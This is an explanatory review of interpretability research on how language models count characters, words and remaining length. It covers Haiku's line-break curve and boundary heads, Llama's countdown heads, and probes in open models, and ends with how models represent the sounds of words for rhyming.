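If a model stored the count in one dimension, each extra character would add a step of length δ. δ would have to be larger than the noise in the hidden state, and the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Normalisation makes this worse because it rescales the hidden state before each part of a layer uses it. Only the vector's direction could then distinguish the counts, and the directions for all 150 would have to fit within 180 degrees.

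A model could instead give each count its own perpendicular direction, but that would take 150 dimensions to represent one quantity. It would also make 42 as different from 43 as from 140, so a small error in the estimate would be as harmful as a large one. A curve avoids both problems because it fits in a few dimensions and gives neighbouring counts similar vectors. Its vectors also have similar lengths.

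Squeezing the curve into so few dimensions has a side effect. As two counts move apart, the similarity between their vectors falls below zero and then becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, after the oscillation that follows a sharp pulse in signal processing, and derive it from a simplified case. Imagine n points on a circle, each with a vector that should resemble those of its near neighbours and be perpendicular to the rest. The desired similarities form a matrix

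X_ij = f(i − j)

where f has a narrow peak at zero. With n dimensions, vectors with exactly these similarities exist: the columns of the square root of X. The best approximation in k dimensions keeps only the k eigenvectors of X with the largest eigenvalues. Each row of X is the row above it shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of such a matrix are sine and cosine waves. Keeping the constant term and the M slowest waves, so that k = 2M + 1, gives

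X̃_ij = (1/n) [ F_0 + 2 Σ_(m=1…M) F_m cos(2πm(i − j)/n) ]

where F_m is the strength of the m-th wave in f, its Fourier coefficient. To make a narrow peak, fast waves have to cancel the slow ones everywhere else. Once the fast waves are gone, the slow ones show up as ripples.

The researchers' example has five dimensions, so M is 2. If the peak is so narrow that the coefficients are nearly equal, the similarity between two points on the circle is proportional to 1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ, where θ is the angle between them. As a fraction of its peak, the similarity is −0.2 a quarter of the way round and +0.2 on the opposite side, although it was meant to be zero at both.

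The real curve doesn't match the circle exactly, because it has two ends and its features widen. Still, Fourier waves explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of PCA directions, which explain the most variance possible. The researchers simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by all the others. These points also settled into a rippled curve.

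Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace similar ripples to the training text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the time between them, so a matrix of these frequencies has the same shifted rows. The researchers proved that simple word-embedding models trained on such statistics give the months wave-shaped coordinates, in which the faster waves form the ripples, and they found matching curves in large language models. This can't directly explain the curve in Haiku, because no word in a text means "42 characters into the line". But rippled curves also form in models that do nothing like line breaking, so the shape alone is poor evidence that a model uses the count.

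### Changing the count

For better evidence, Gurnee and colleagues intervened on the curve. They first removed, at one early layer, the directions in which the average states for different counts vary most, and compared this with removing the same number of random directions. Removing the count directions made predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and changed them little elsewhere. This kind of ablation can also destroy unrelated information that shares the same directions, but the researchers consider this less likely here because the count is active on almost every token, which leaves little room for other information in those directions.

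Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* supports this reading. In a small transformer trained only to break lines, the same kind of ablation had no effect early in training and became more harmful as the curve formed.

The second experiment replaced one count with another. With μ_c as the average hidden state at count c, the researchers changed the state at the end of the aluminum prompt to

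h_patched = h − μ_42 + μ_c

They did this in three adjacent early layers. They also adjusted the preceding token, "also", to keep its count six characters behind. If the model uses the count, a low enough c should leave room for "aluminum" on the line. The substitution changed whether the model broke the line, even when it was limited to the six dimensions of the curve.

This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most counts of repeated items. When Dai and Fan moved a hidden state along their probe's direction at the end of a prompt, the answer hardly changed. The character-count experiment moved the state in early layers along the curve the model uses to represent the count, and the output changed accordingly. However, that experiment used a single prompt, while the ablation covered many texts.

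### Comparing the count with the line width

The model stores the width of a line at the line break that ends it. To find out how much space is left, it has to compare this width with the count at the current token, and attention does the comparison. If W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce a head's queries and keys, c_i is the vector for count i and w_k is the vector for width k, the part of the attention score that depends on the count and the width is

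s(i, k) = (W_Q c_i) · (W_K w_k)

Gurnee and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the count vectors and the width vectors. In the hidden state, a count is most similar to the equal width, but the cosine never exceeds about 0.25. After one particular head applies its W_Q and W_K matrices, the highest cosine is close to 1 and occurs where the count is slightly smaller than the width. The matrices of a random head in the same layer produce almost no pattern. The first head, which the researchers call a boundary head, therefore rotates one curve onto the other with a small offset, so at any line width it attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

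The waves in the toy model explain why one matrix can do this. Each wave occupies a pair of dimensions, one for the cosine and one for the sine. Moving s places along the curve rotates the m-th pair by an angle of 2πms/n. A single linear map can perform all these rotations at once, which slides the whole curve along itself. Such a map may not exist for an arbitrary bent curve. In one dimension, rotation is impossible, so the score would be proportional to the count times the width and would keep growing along the line, with no peak near the end.

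The ringing carries over to these scores as weaker side peaks. They do little harm, because the softmax that turns scores into attention weights favours the highest score.

One boundary head can't measure the remaining space by itself. The first head's output, for example, is similar with 5 and 17 characters left. Two more heads in the same layer have different offsets. The first head's output changes most when 0–10 or 15–20 characters remain, the second's at 10–20 and the third's at 5–15. Each output lies almost on a straight line, but their sum forms a two-dimensional curve with evenly spaced values. After finding one such head, the researchers correctly predicted that there would be others, because one head could not have produced the curve.

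The researchers repeated both interventions on the representation of the number of characters remaining. Removing its two-dimensional subspace mainly damaged the prediction of line breaks. Replacing the state with the average for a different number of remaining characters changed the probability of a line break in the aluminum prompt.

### Finding the boundary heads through their attention scores

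The first attribution graph had edges from the previous line break to features that predict a new one, but with its attention weights frozen it couldn't explain this comparison. The method of Kamath and colleagues fills the gap. An attention score, before the softmax, is a product of two hidden states. If each state is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair:

s = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + remainder

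Here a_i and u_i are the activity and direction of feature i at the current token, b_j and v_j are those of feature j at the earlier token, and W_QK is W_Qᵀ W_K. The remainder contains the biases and the part of each state that the dictionary doesn't capture. The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend to the earlier token.

Researchers also need to know which heads matter for an edge. In the earlier graphs, an edge could run through chains of heads in many layers, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers the edge spans. Kamath and colleagues instead use features of the hidden state at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of attention, and then calculate how much each head contributed to it. This still doesn't fully explain where a head attends, because the softmax makes each token's share of attention depend on the other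 tokens' scores. The terms for one token explain its score, but not why the other tokens received less attention, which researchers still have to check by hand.

In the line-breaking graph, the feature that contributed most on the current token's side represented a count of 35–50 characters, and the one that contributed most on the line break's side represented a previous line of 40–60 characters. Several such features were often active at once, at different strengths, so the researchers suspected that they were pieces of a curve.

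Gurnee and colleagues had first tried to understand line breaking with probes and patching alone, partly to test whether features were worth the trouble. They made little progress. They didn't know to separate the character count from the line width, so they trained probes for quantities that mixed the two. They also didn't expect the width to be present only at line breaks, and they began with probes that read a single direction. A probe may therefore fail because the researcher trained it for the wrong quantity. The features were also confusing at first, because dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and only tests on text of known widths revealed what each one tracked.

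### Deciding whether the next word fits

The boundary features respond to the space left on the line, whatever the next word is. Features later in the model take both the space and the next word into account. The most influential feature in the aluminum graph is active when the next word would cross the limit, and it makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Its two largest inputs are a boundary feature and a feature that promotes "aluminum". Other features do the reverse when the next word only just fits.

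To see how the model combines the two lengths, the researchers averaged hidden states about 90% of the way through the layers, for each number of characters remaining (r) and each length of the next token (t). The two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The average state for a given pair is roughly the sum of a vector p_r for the space and a vector q_t for the token, and a single direction n can read off the difference:

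n · (p_r + q_t) ≈ α(r − t) + β

where α and β are constants. The token fits when r − t is zero or more, so one flat plane separates the cases that need a line break from those that don't. On real text this plane had an AUC of 0.91. In other words, given one random place where the line should break and one where it should not, it ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from the plane itself, and others from the model expecting the wrong word.

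Haiku probably compares the space left on the line with the length of the word it most expects. A more thorough method would be to take the probability of every word that is too long and add it to that of the line break. The researchers tested for this by removing the line breaks from a prompt and comparing the model's predictions at the same place. The two sets of predictions were quite different, so Haiku doesn't seem to use this method.

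Gurnee and colleagues call "aluminum" the planned next word. It comes two tokens ahead, after the line break, and its length helped determine that the model would output the line break first, which resembles backward planning. But "aluminum" may only have been the leading candidate for the next token until the line break displaced it. Nobody tested whether this early representation also causes the model to write "aluminum" on the new line, as Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning requires. The rhyme experiments on the same model are a better test because the rhyme word comes several tokens later.

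After a line break, the model also uses the space left on the previous line to help predict the next word. Some features record how many characters were left, and the next word must have been too long to fit.

### How the first two layers count

Each token's embedding encodes the token's length. When the embeddings are averaged for each length from 1 to 14 characters, the averages form a rough circle with a ripple in the third dimension. Attention heads combine these lengths into a character count. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention affects the count four times as much as the MLPs, and they focused their analysis on the heads in the first two layers.

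They begin with an idealised counter made of one head. By default the head puts all its attention on the last line break, where its output is zero. Each later token takes a small share α of the attention and contributes a vector in a fixed direction u, scaled by its length ℓ_t. The output is

Σ_t α ℓ_t u = α C u

where C is the character count. This works until the tokens have used up all the attention, after 1/α of them, and it can only produce points on a straight ray.

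The real heads also use the last line break as an anchor, but they make rougher estimates. A head attends only to the line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over a limited number of recent tokens. How much attention the line break still gets indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains. The head multiplies this by an average token length of about four characters and corrects the result if the tokens it attends to are unusually short or long. One first-layer head, called L0H1, attends to the line break for about four tokens and then to the previous four to eight. It writes the following to the hidden state:

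| What L0H1 attends to | Counts it promotes | Counts it suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| The last line break | 5–20 | 30–80 |
| Tokens of average length | about 40 | – |
| Tokens under 4 characters | 10–35 | above 40 |
| Tokens of 5 characters or more | above 40 | 10–35 |

The default of 40 characters comes from about eight tokens of about five characters each, including spaces. The last line of the aluminum prompt is close to this. It has 42 characters, and it has eight tokens if each word, the number and the comma are one token each.

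Other heads shift their attention away from the line break at different points, so together they cover the whole line. The output of each first-layer head lies along what looks like a straight ray, and the outputs add up to a curve. Five first-layer heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Second-layer heads combine this estimate with the token lengths to refine it, and 11 heads from both layers together reach 0.97.

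### Text that disrupts the count

If heads count from the last line break, a different starting point should throw off the count. The researchers looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of text and found such a starting point in git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file. In a diff, "@@" marks the position of a change, and it can make sense to count from there. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to "@@".

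Gurnee and colleagues then put "@@" into the aluminum prompt, where it has no meaning, without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to "@@" as well as to the line break, and the model no longer reliably predicted a new line. Inserting "@@" also misleads the model when a prompt explicitly asks which of two pieces of text is shorter, as if the model were measuring from "@@" instead of from the beginning. If the text after "@@" is longer than the alternative, the model chooses the alternative.

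As a control, the researchers tried 180 different two-character insertions. Most lowered the probability of a line break moderately, and a line break usually remained the most likely token. A few had a much larger effect, and these were mostly pairs that occur in code or as separators, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Insertions that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

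The "@@" test is good evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers predicted its effect from what the heads do and changed only ordinary text. The correlation across the other insertions is weaker support, because a pair of characters from code might also make the model expect code, which follows different rules for line breaks.

Heads that measure line width can have other functions that a line-breaking experiment would not reveal. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined how one of these heads behaves across a broad range of text. The head also links the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens of a year such as 1776, though the link between year tokens is strong only for years from 1000 to 1986. Switching off the whole head to test its role in line breaking would therefore disrupt these other functions too.

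### Two descriptions of one mechanism

The ten features and the curve describe the same representation of the count. The boundary step can be described as a long list of interactions between count features and width features, each with its own strength, or, using curves, as one rotation with an offset. Gurnee and colleagues say the feature description may be accurate but is needlessly complicated, which they call a "complexity tax". Training a dictionary finds the features automatically, but fitting the curve took much of the researchers' time and was possible only because they knew which number to vary.

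Features also divide some curves more neatly than others. In Haiku, count features had very similar ranges across dictionaries of different sizes, although a few covered the same counts but responded most to different line widths. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports less neat divisions for years, colours, temperatures and days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B. The dictionaries spread each curve over many partly redundant features, whereas an ideal dictionary would use about as many features as the curve has dimensions, and the same ones at every point. For years, some features respond to the last digit and become active once a decade, while others respond to the decade itself. If each feature covers only a stretch of the curve, changing one can push the hidden state off the curve, which may be why steering with single features often works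 badly.

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to find such groups of features without knowing the concept in advance. They recorded only whether each feature was on (s_i = 1) or off (s_i = −1) and fitted the model

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ_(i<j) J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i )

The term h_i accounts for how often a feature is active overall. J_ij is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other, as features for separate stretches of a curve do. Grouping features with strongly positive or negative J_ij recovered the curves for temperature and colour, and also revealed a previously unknown curve for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. The authors still call this a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

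*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (T-Tech, 2026) reports similar curves in several open models. But line breaking may be an unusually clean case. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar) reports clean one-dimensional curves only for quantities that a model can compute locally from the tokens, not for those that require combining information across positions.

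Even in Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one line width. It might take the longest line or an average that favours recent ones, which would give different results in a document whose width changes. They also did not establish how the model deals with uncertainty in its count, or what it does when several next words of different lengths are about equally likely. Words of more than one token are a further problem, because the plane they found uses the length of the next token, and a long word's first token can fit on a line when the whole word does not.

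## Counting down to a target length in Llama-3.1-70B and other models

Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line by comparing a character count with a line width that it infers from earlier lines. A model needs to make a similar comparison when asked to "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word telescope", but the unit is words and the prompt states the target. To make "telescope" the tenth word, the model needs some measure of how many words are left.

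Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta with 80 layers, computes this measure with a small group of attention heads. Researchers used activation patching to find where the model uses the target length. Replacing the stored length can change the sentence only if a later layer still uses it. The last layer to use it is layer 18, less than a quarter of the way through the network. Three heads in that layer, L18H24, L18H28 and L18H30 (layer 18, heads 24, 28 and 30), produce larger outputs as the end of the sentence approaches. These countdown heads compare the current position with the target length, and their outputs encode the distance to the end.

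### Lengths the model has to infer

Many texts have an unstated fixed length. If a prompt contains several DNA sequences of equal length, or several equally long base64 strings (binary data written as ordinary characters), the next one will probably have that length too. On both kinds of string, Llama stores the length at the closing delimiter, the character that marks the end of a string. Haiku similarly stores a line's width at the line break. In both cases, this is the first token at which the full length is known.

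The countdown heads handle both these inferred lengths and stated ones. The model's representations of the two are nearly linear functions of each other, with an r² of 0.93 to 0.97. The shared heads are better evidence of a shared mechanism than this linear match, which isn't strong evidence because any two quantities that rise steadily with length will match fairly well.

To see how a head makes the comparison, the researchers took its queries at each position p and its keys for each target length L. They subtracted the average query and the average key, and computed the cosine similarity

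sim(p, L) = cos(q_p − q̄, k_L − k̄)

For L18H24 and L18H30, the similarity is highest where p and L are about equal. Their attention to the stored length should therefore increase as the position approaches that length, which would explain why the output grows. L18H28 is slightly offset because its queries best match the keys for lengths a little greater than the current position, so it responds earlier. Haiku's boundary heads also differ in their offsets.

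The similarity falls away from its peak and then rises slightly, which is the ringing that Gurnee and colleagues found in Haiku. The alignment between queries and keys is better evidence that the two models count in the same way, because it lets a head detect that the end is near.

### Tweets, hashes and table cells

The researchers then looked for other texts in which these heads count down. From the sentence task they built one probe for each distance d from the end:

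v_d = (mean of a at distance d) − (mean of a at all other distances)

Here a is the attention output of layer 18. The dot product of v_d with a at any token gives a score. A high score means the heads are behaving as they do d words before the end of a sentence. The researchers scored 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large public collection, and 5,000 chat conversations. A language model summarised the high-scoring texts, and the researchers picked out the interesting ones by hand.

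| Text with high scores near its end | What fixes the length |
|---|---|
| Tweets quoted in news articles | The usual limit of 280 characters |
| SHA-256 hashes (digital fingerprints of files) | The prefix "sha256", which implies 64 characters |
| Cells of tables drawn with plain characters | The width of the cells in the row above |
| A series of coin tosses | A number given earlier in the same reply |
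| A number rounded to about 15 digits | The user's request |

Tweets are the most surprising case because nothing in these articles marks where a tweet begins, so the model has to detect the tweet before it can apply the length limit. The probe also responded to haikus, which have three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Its score was highest at the line break after the second line and negative at the line break after the first, so the heads seem to track the whole poem and not only the current line.

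The probes came from sentences measured in words, yet they respond to text measured in characters, coin tosses or three-digit tokens. The scores don't show whether the heads adjust to the unit each context uses or carry a vaguer signal that something of fixed length is about to end. Because the researchers chose the examples by hand, the survey also doesn't show how often the heads are active for unrelated reasons. A high score on a tweet doesn't mean that the model needs the heads to finish it. Testing that would require ablating the heads on tweets.

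### The character-count curve in open models

Llama's countdown resembles Haiku's line breaking, but Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers can't repeat the original experiments on it. Viacheslav Sinii and Nikita Balagansky of T-Tech looked for the character-count curve in open models instead. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, checked whether each model predicted the line breaks, and fitted a linear probe for the character count at every layer.

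| Model | Correct line breaks | Best probe R² | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.74 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 |
| GPT-2 (accuracy for the whole family) | 12.3–19.7% | 0.36 | 6 |

GPT-2-XL is several times larger than Pythia-410m but predicts only 19.7% of the line breaks, compared with 63.8% for Pythia-410m, so size doesn't explain these differences. T-Tech suggest that the training data matters more, in particular how much fixed-width text it contains. A probe's score is also a poor guide to behaviour. The smaller of the two Pythia models has a slightly higher R² than the larger one but predicts far fewer line breaks correctly.

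The count is easiest to read in layers 3 to 6 of most of the open models, and never easiest in the first two, whereas in Haiku it is already clear after the second layer. The open models' curves are also simpler than Haiku's. In Llama-3.1-8B, three directions account for 97% of the variance among the average states, while in Haiku six account for 95%. As in Haiku, individual sparse features each respond to a limited range of the count, and together they cover nearly the whole line. The automatically generated labels for these features often did not mention this, so a researcher searching by label could have overlooked them.

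Two other findings may be artifacts of the method. T-Tech report that the curve makes one full turn in about 155 characters, close to the line width of 150. But the principal components of any smooth curve tend to be slow waves fitted to the range averaged over, so the match might disappear with another range. They also report that the curve turns clockwise in some models and anticlockwise in others. The sign of each PCA axis is arbitrary, so this difference probably isn't real.

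The fixed width is a more serious problem. If every line is about 150 characters long, a token 100 characters into the line always has about 50 left. A probe for the count would work just as well if the model represented only the space remaining. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this by using many widths.

### Repairing the curve

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses the curve. T-Tech's probes and plots don't show that the open models use it. Todd, Haklay and colleagues wrapped documents at widths of up to 300 characters and measured how far the model's first predicted line break fell from the right place, allowing for the length of the next word. The average error was 13.5 characters. When they removed the three directions that contain the curve at layer 5, the error rose sharply at every width they tested. Removing three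 random directions made almost no difference.

They then tried to improve the model by tidying its curve. Individual hidden states scatter around the average for their count, and an ideal helix explained 69% of the variance of the states within the three dimensions they read out. The target for count v was the point

u_v = (cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T), v/T)

where T is the number of characters in one turn. The researchers trained a small set of added weights to move the average state for each count towards its target, while controlling how much individual states scattered around the average. This training never scored the model's output. A second version of the model received ordinary training on predicting line breaks.

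| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Fit to the ideal helix (R²) | Average error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Trained to predict line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| Trained only to match the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 |

Training on the shape alone nearly halved the error. With five or more earlier lines, the error was within 0.4 characters of the ordinary method's. This suggests that the helix is a good description of something the model uses.

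A further experiment suggests that a cleaner count does not explain the better line breaks. When Todd and colleagues copied only the helix coordinates from each trained model into the original, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. Copying a different low-dimensional part of the state, or the states of later layers, recovered much more of the improvement. The pattern was the same for questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Training only on the circular representations of the numbers raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, but copying the cleaner circles into the original model raised it only to 37.3%.

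The original model depends on these three directions, but blur in the curve is probably not the main cause of its errors. Training towards the helix must also have changed something outside the helix. Without the patching test, the training's success would have looked like proof that the researchers had found and fixed the faulty part.

Chaudhari trained a small transformer to break lines of one fixed width. The curve formed abruptly, in a phase change, as the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Chaudhari describes this as an escape from a saddle, a region where the training loss is nearly flat but slopes downwards in a few directions. During the change, the loss briefly curved downwards along one direction, and the attention weights were updated in only a few directions. Starting from smaller weights delayed the change. A model with one task and one line width is much simpler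 than Haiku, so the larger model may have learned to count more gradually.

### Brackets, indentation and tables

If the curve is a general solution, it should also appear for other ordered quantities. Bassi and Tomar looked for it in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, using bracket nesting depth, Python indentation, the row and column of a table cell, and the order of magnitude of a number. They fitted probes for each quantity, then averaged the hidden states for each value and counted how many directions were needed to explain 90% of the variance among the averages.

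| Quantity | Best probe score on new data | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Table column | 98–99.6% | 1 |
| Bracket depth | 53–57% | 1 |
| Indentation | 94–95% | 2–3 |
| Table row | 75–82% | 1–4 |
| Order of magnitude | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

Order of magnitude is the clearest negative case. The averages do not progress in order from small numbers to large ones, and sparse features respond erratically to the values, though a probe can still partly recover the quantity.

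The result for brackets is weaker than the single direction suggests. The probes were right at least 99% of the time on their training data but only 53–57% of the time on new data, so they had mostly learned accidental associations between particular brackets and depths. In Gemma-2-2B, the average states for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, and only depth 0 differs clearly from the rest. One direction might explain most of the variance only because it separates text outside any brackets from text inside them, which takes no counting.

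Bassi and Tomar say that a model can compute bracket depth and table column from the current token alone, and that this explains the single direction. I don't find this convincing. The same closing bracket can occur at any depth, so computing the depth also requires the earlier brackets. The character count in Haiku depends on every token since the last line break, and it has one of the cleanest curves found so far.

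They also searched for heads that rearrange a curve, as Haiku's boundary heads do. For each head, they compared the distances between the average states before and after applying its query matrix:

twist = 1 − corr(d_resid, d_Q)

For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B but no more than 0.33 in the Gemma models. The high-scoring heads in Qwen3-4B kept the levels in order. For order of magnitude, Qwen3-4B also had a head that scored 0.72, but the heads that twisted most scrambled the order. The low scores in Gemma don't rule out a mechanism like Haiku's, because the boundary heads mainly apply a rotation, and a pure rotation leaves every distance unchanged and would score zero.

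Bassi and Tomar tested whether the main directions matter by replacing each state's position along the top three with that of a state with a different value. For indentation in Qwen3-4B, the probe's accuracy fell from 90% to 38%, while changing three random directions had no effect. Bassi and Tomar call this causal confirmation in their summary but are more careful in the full paper. They measured the effect on the probe, not on the text the model writes, so the result shows only where the information is concentrated.

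Different quantities may have separate representations even when those representations have similar shapes. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) examined digits, months and adjectives of size in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model arranged each set in order within a few dimensions, but each set had its own subspace, and there seemed to be no common direction for "further along in the order". The similarity across models and tasks is therefore more in the type of solution than in a shared counter. Llama's countdown heads are unusual because they serve several tasks.

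### The length of a whole response

In all the countdown tasks, something in the text fixes the target. An answer to an ordinary question has no set length, but hidden states still contain information about how long it will be. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, had chat models answer questions and fitted linear probes to the number of tokens remaining at each token t,

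r_t = T − t

where T is the length of the full response. They compared this with two simpler predictors. One always gives the median number of remaining tokens. The other reads the hidden state once, at the end of the prompt, estimates the total length, and subtracts one for every token written. The average errors for Llama-3.1-8B, in tokens, were:

| Task | Always the median | One estimate, then subtraction | Probe at every token |
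|---|---|---|---|
| Counting down from a given number | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| Trivia | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

Part of this is unsurprising, since harder questions tend to get longer answers. On the mathematics problems, a predictor that used only the prompt's length and words achieved about half of the improvement over guessing the median length that the probe achieved at the end of the prompt. The probe's error there, 42.3 tokens, is close to the lowest any predictor could achieve, because the models pick tokens partly at random and ten answers to the same problem differ from their typical length by about 35 tokens on average. In some tasks, the probe predicts length better from later states, so the information about length changes as the answer develops.

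Probes trained on ordinary questions often worked on other tasks, beating the median on 29 of 44 other combinations of model and task. Probes trained on counting up or down did so on only 2 of 28, both from counting up to counting down. When a model recites numbers, a probe can work out how many are left from the current number, without learning anything useful about other answers. The signal in ordinary answers may therefore not come from the same source as the signal in an explicit countdown.

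Merzouk and colleagues also examined points where a model reconsiders its answer. In Qwen3-4B's answers to the mathematics problems, the probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens at the word "Wait", but fell by 0.7 at similar positions elsewhere. The rise might mean that the model represents the extra work to come. But long passages usually follow "Wait", so the probe could have learned to add tokens whenever the word appears.

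Steering gives some causal evidence. Adding the probe's direction at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B lengthened the average answer from 227 to 283 tokens, and subtracting it shortened the average to 155. At layer 16, a smaller addition made two thirds of the answers run to the 1,024-token limit. The researchers didn't try random directions of the same size, so the effect may not be specific to length. As with any steering experiment, it's also unclear whether the model uses this direction without steering.

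Rufail, Huang and colleagues come closer to testing normal use in *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*. In models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, they found a curve that makes one turn over a written chain of reasoning. Removing the attention heads most responsible for the curve made responses much longer, as one would expect if the models used it to judge when to stop. But when the researchers replaced the natural curve with a perfectly regular one, the reasoning collapsed, and they concluded that the same directions also carry numerical content. Damaged arithmetic might therefore partly explain the longer responses. Results from probes for progress are similarly ambiguous. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) cautions that labels based on the fraction of a response already written partly reflect token position and expected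 length, so a probe can predict them without tracking the reasoning itself.

### Whether a countdown is a plan

Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" because they haven't shown that the model uses the estimate. Even a countdown that a model uses doesn't meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition, because a representation of "three words left" doesn't specify any of those words.

Under a looser definition that treats the ending itself as the planned item, the countdown in a DNA string would resemble forward planning, because a representation formed earlier helps cause the closing delimiter to appear at a certain point. It still wouldn't be backward planning, because any letter can come just before the delimiter, so the model doesn't need to choose the earlier letters to suit the ending.

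The telescope sentence is a harder case, because "telescope" needs a lead-in such as "through the", which has to start when three words remain. The model would be planning backward if it chose the lead-in using both the last word, given in the prompt, and the timing from the countdown heads. Researchers could test this by changing the internal count partway through the sentence. If the lead-in moved along with "telescope", the model would be preparing for the word, but if "telescope" appeared abruptly at the new position, the model would only be counting. Even if the model did prepare for the final word, the user would have chosen it, and making that choice is part of what people usually mean by planning.

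## How a model represents the sound of words

In a rhyming couplet, unlike in the telescope sentence, the model has to choose the last word itself, and the choice depends on how words sound. The model receives only an embedding for each token, not its sound or letters, yet models still rhyme "night" with "kite".

Language models must learn how words sound from indirect evidence in the training text. Rhyming words appear at the ends of lines in poems and songs, dictionaries print pronunciations, and people write "an hour" but "a university". A model could memorise such facts word by word, or it could form a general representation of sound and use that to rhyme.

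### How researchers score a rhyme

*How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (Liao and Shi, 2026) defines a perfect rhyme as one in which two words share the stressed vowel and every sound after it, whatever their spelling. "Night" and "kite" qualify, but "cough" and "tough" don't. In a vowel-only rhyme, such as "craze" and "page", only the vowel has to match.

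Researchers usually look up a word's sounds in the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, which transcribes English words with 39 symbols. "Cat" is K AE T. A digit after a vowel gives its stress. "Addition" and "nutrition" both end in IH1 SH AH0 N, where the 1 marks the main stress. Hanna and Ameisen used the dictionary to compare the last words of the two lines in couplets that Qwen-3 models completed. The 14-billion-parameter model produced exact rhymes about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting matching vowels as rhymes.

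These scores depend on the rule, as some of the Qwen-3 endings show:

| First line ends in | Second line ends in | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| breath | tread | The vowel matches but the last consonant does not |
| trees | leaves | The vowel and last consonant match, but "leaves" has a "v" between them |
| trees | decreases | The stressed vowel matches, but "decreases" has an extra syllable |
| root | fruit | They rhyme in only one of the two common pronunciations of "root" |

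Ignoring stress causes other errors. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) sorts the word features of a transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B by their dictionary endings and obtains 12 rhyme groups. One group pairs "the" with "le", which share only an unstressed vowel. The groups are also weak evidence about the model, because almost any list of common words contains some that rhyme.

Maar and colleagues listed the words in each of ten rhyme families instead of using the dictionary, so their scoring covers only those families. Perfect scores aren't a realistic standard, since *P-CoT* (2025) gives a human baseline of 86.4 for common words and 60.4 for rare ones on a test of finding rhymes for English words.

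### Separating sound from spelling

English spelling is a fair guide to sound, so a probe that seems to detect sound may be detecting spelling. Liao and Shi tried to prevent this by choosing rhyming pairs whose last three letters differ. They gave models 200 of these pairs and 200 pairs that don't rhyme, and fitted a probe to the hidden state at the last token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's accuracy reached 79.8%, compared with about 50% for random vectors.

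That comparison probably overstates what the model computes about rhyme. The probe already scored 72.5% on the embeddings, where the hidden state at the last token contains nothing about the first word. One word isn't enough to determine whether a pair rhymes, so the words in the two sets must differ in some other way that the probe detected. The rise of about 7 points in later layers is a better estimate.

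Liao and Shi also put slashes between the letters, which forces the model to read "boy" as separate characters. The best accuracy rose to 85.1% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 66.2% to 79.1% in the much smaller GPT-2. They conclude that ordinary tokens are too coarse to capture rhyme well. But the slashes did not reliably help when they asked models directly whether two words rhyme, so the models did not always use the extra information in their hidden states to answer.

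The choice between "a" and "an" provides a cleaner test because it depends on the first sound of the next word. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) fitted a linear classifier to the embeddings of words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana". They then tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university", where a classifier that had learned only first letters would always be wrong. It got all 41 exceptions right in Llama-3.2-3B, 39 of 41 in Qwen2.5-3B and 49 of 50 in Gemma-3-1B. After they removed the classifier's direction from the embeddings, a new classifier did no better than chance on ordinary words, so the information lies along a single direction.

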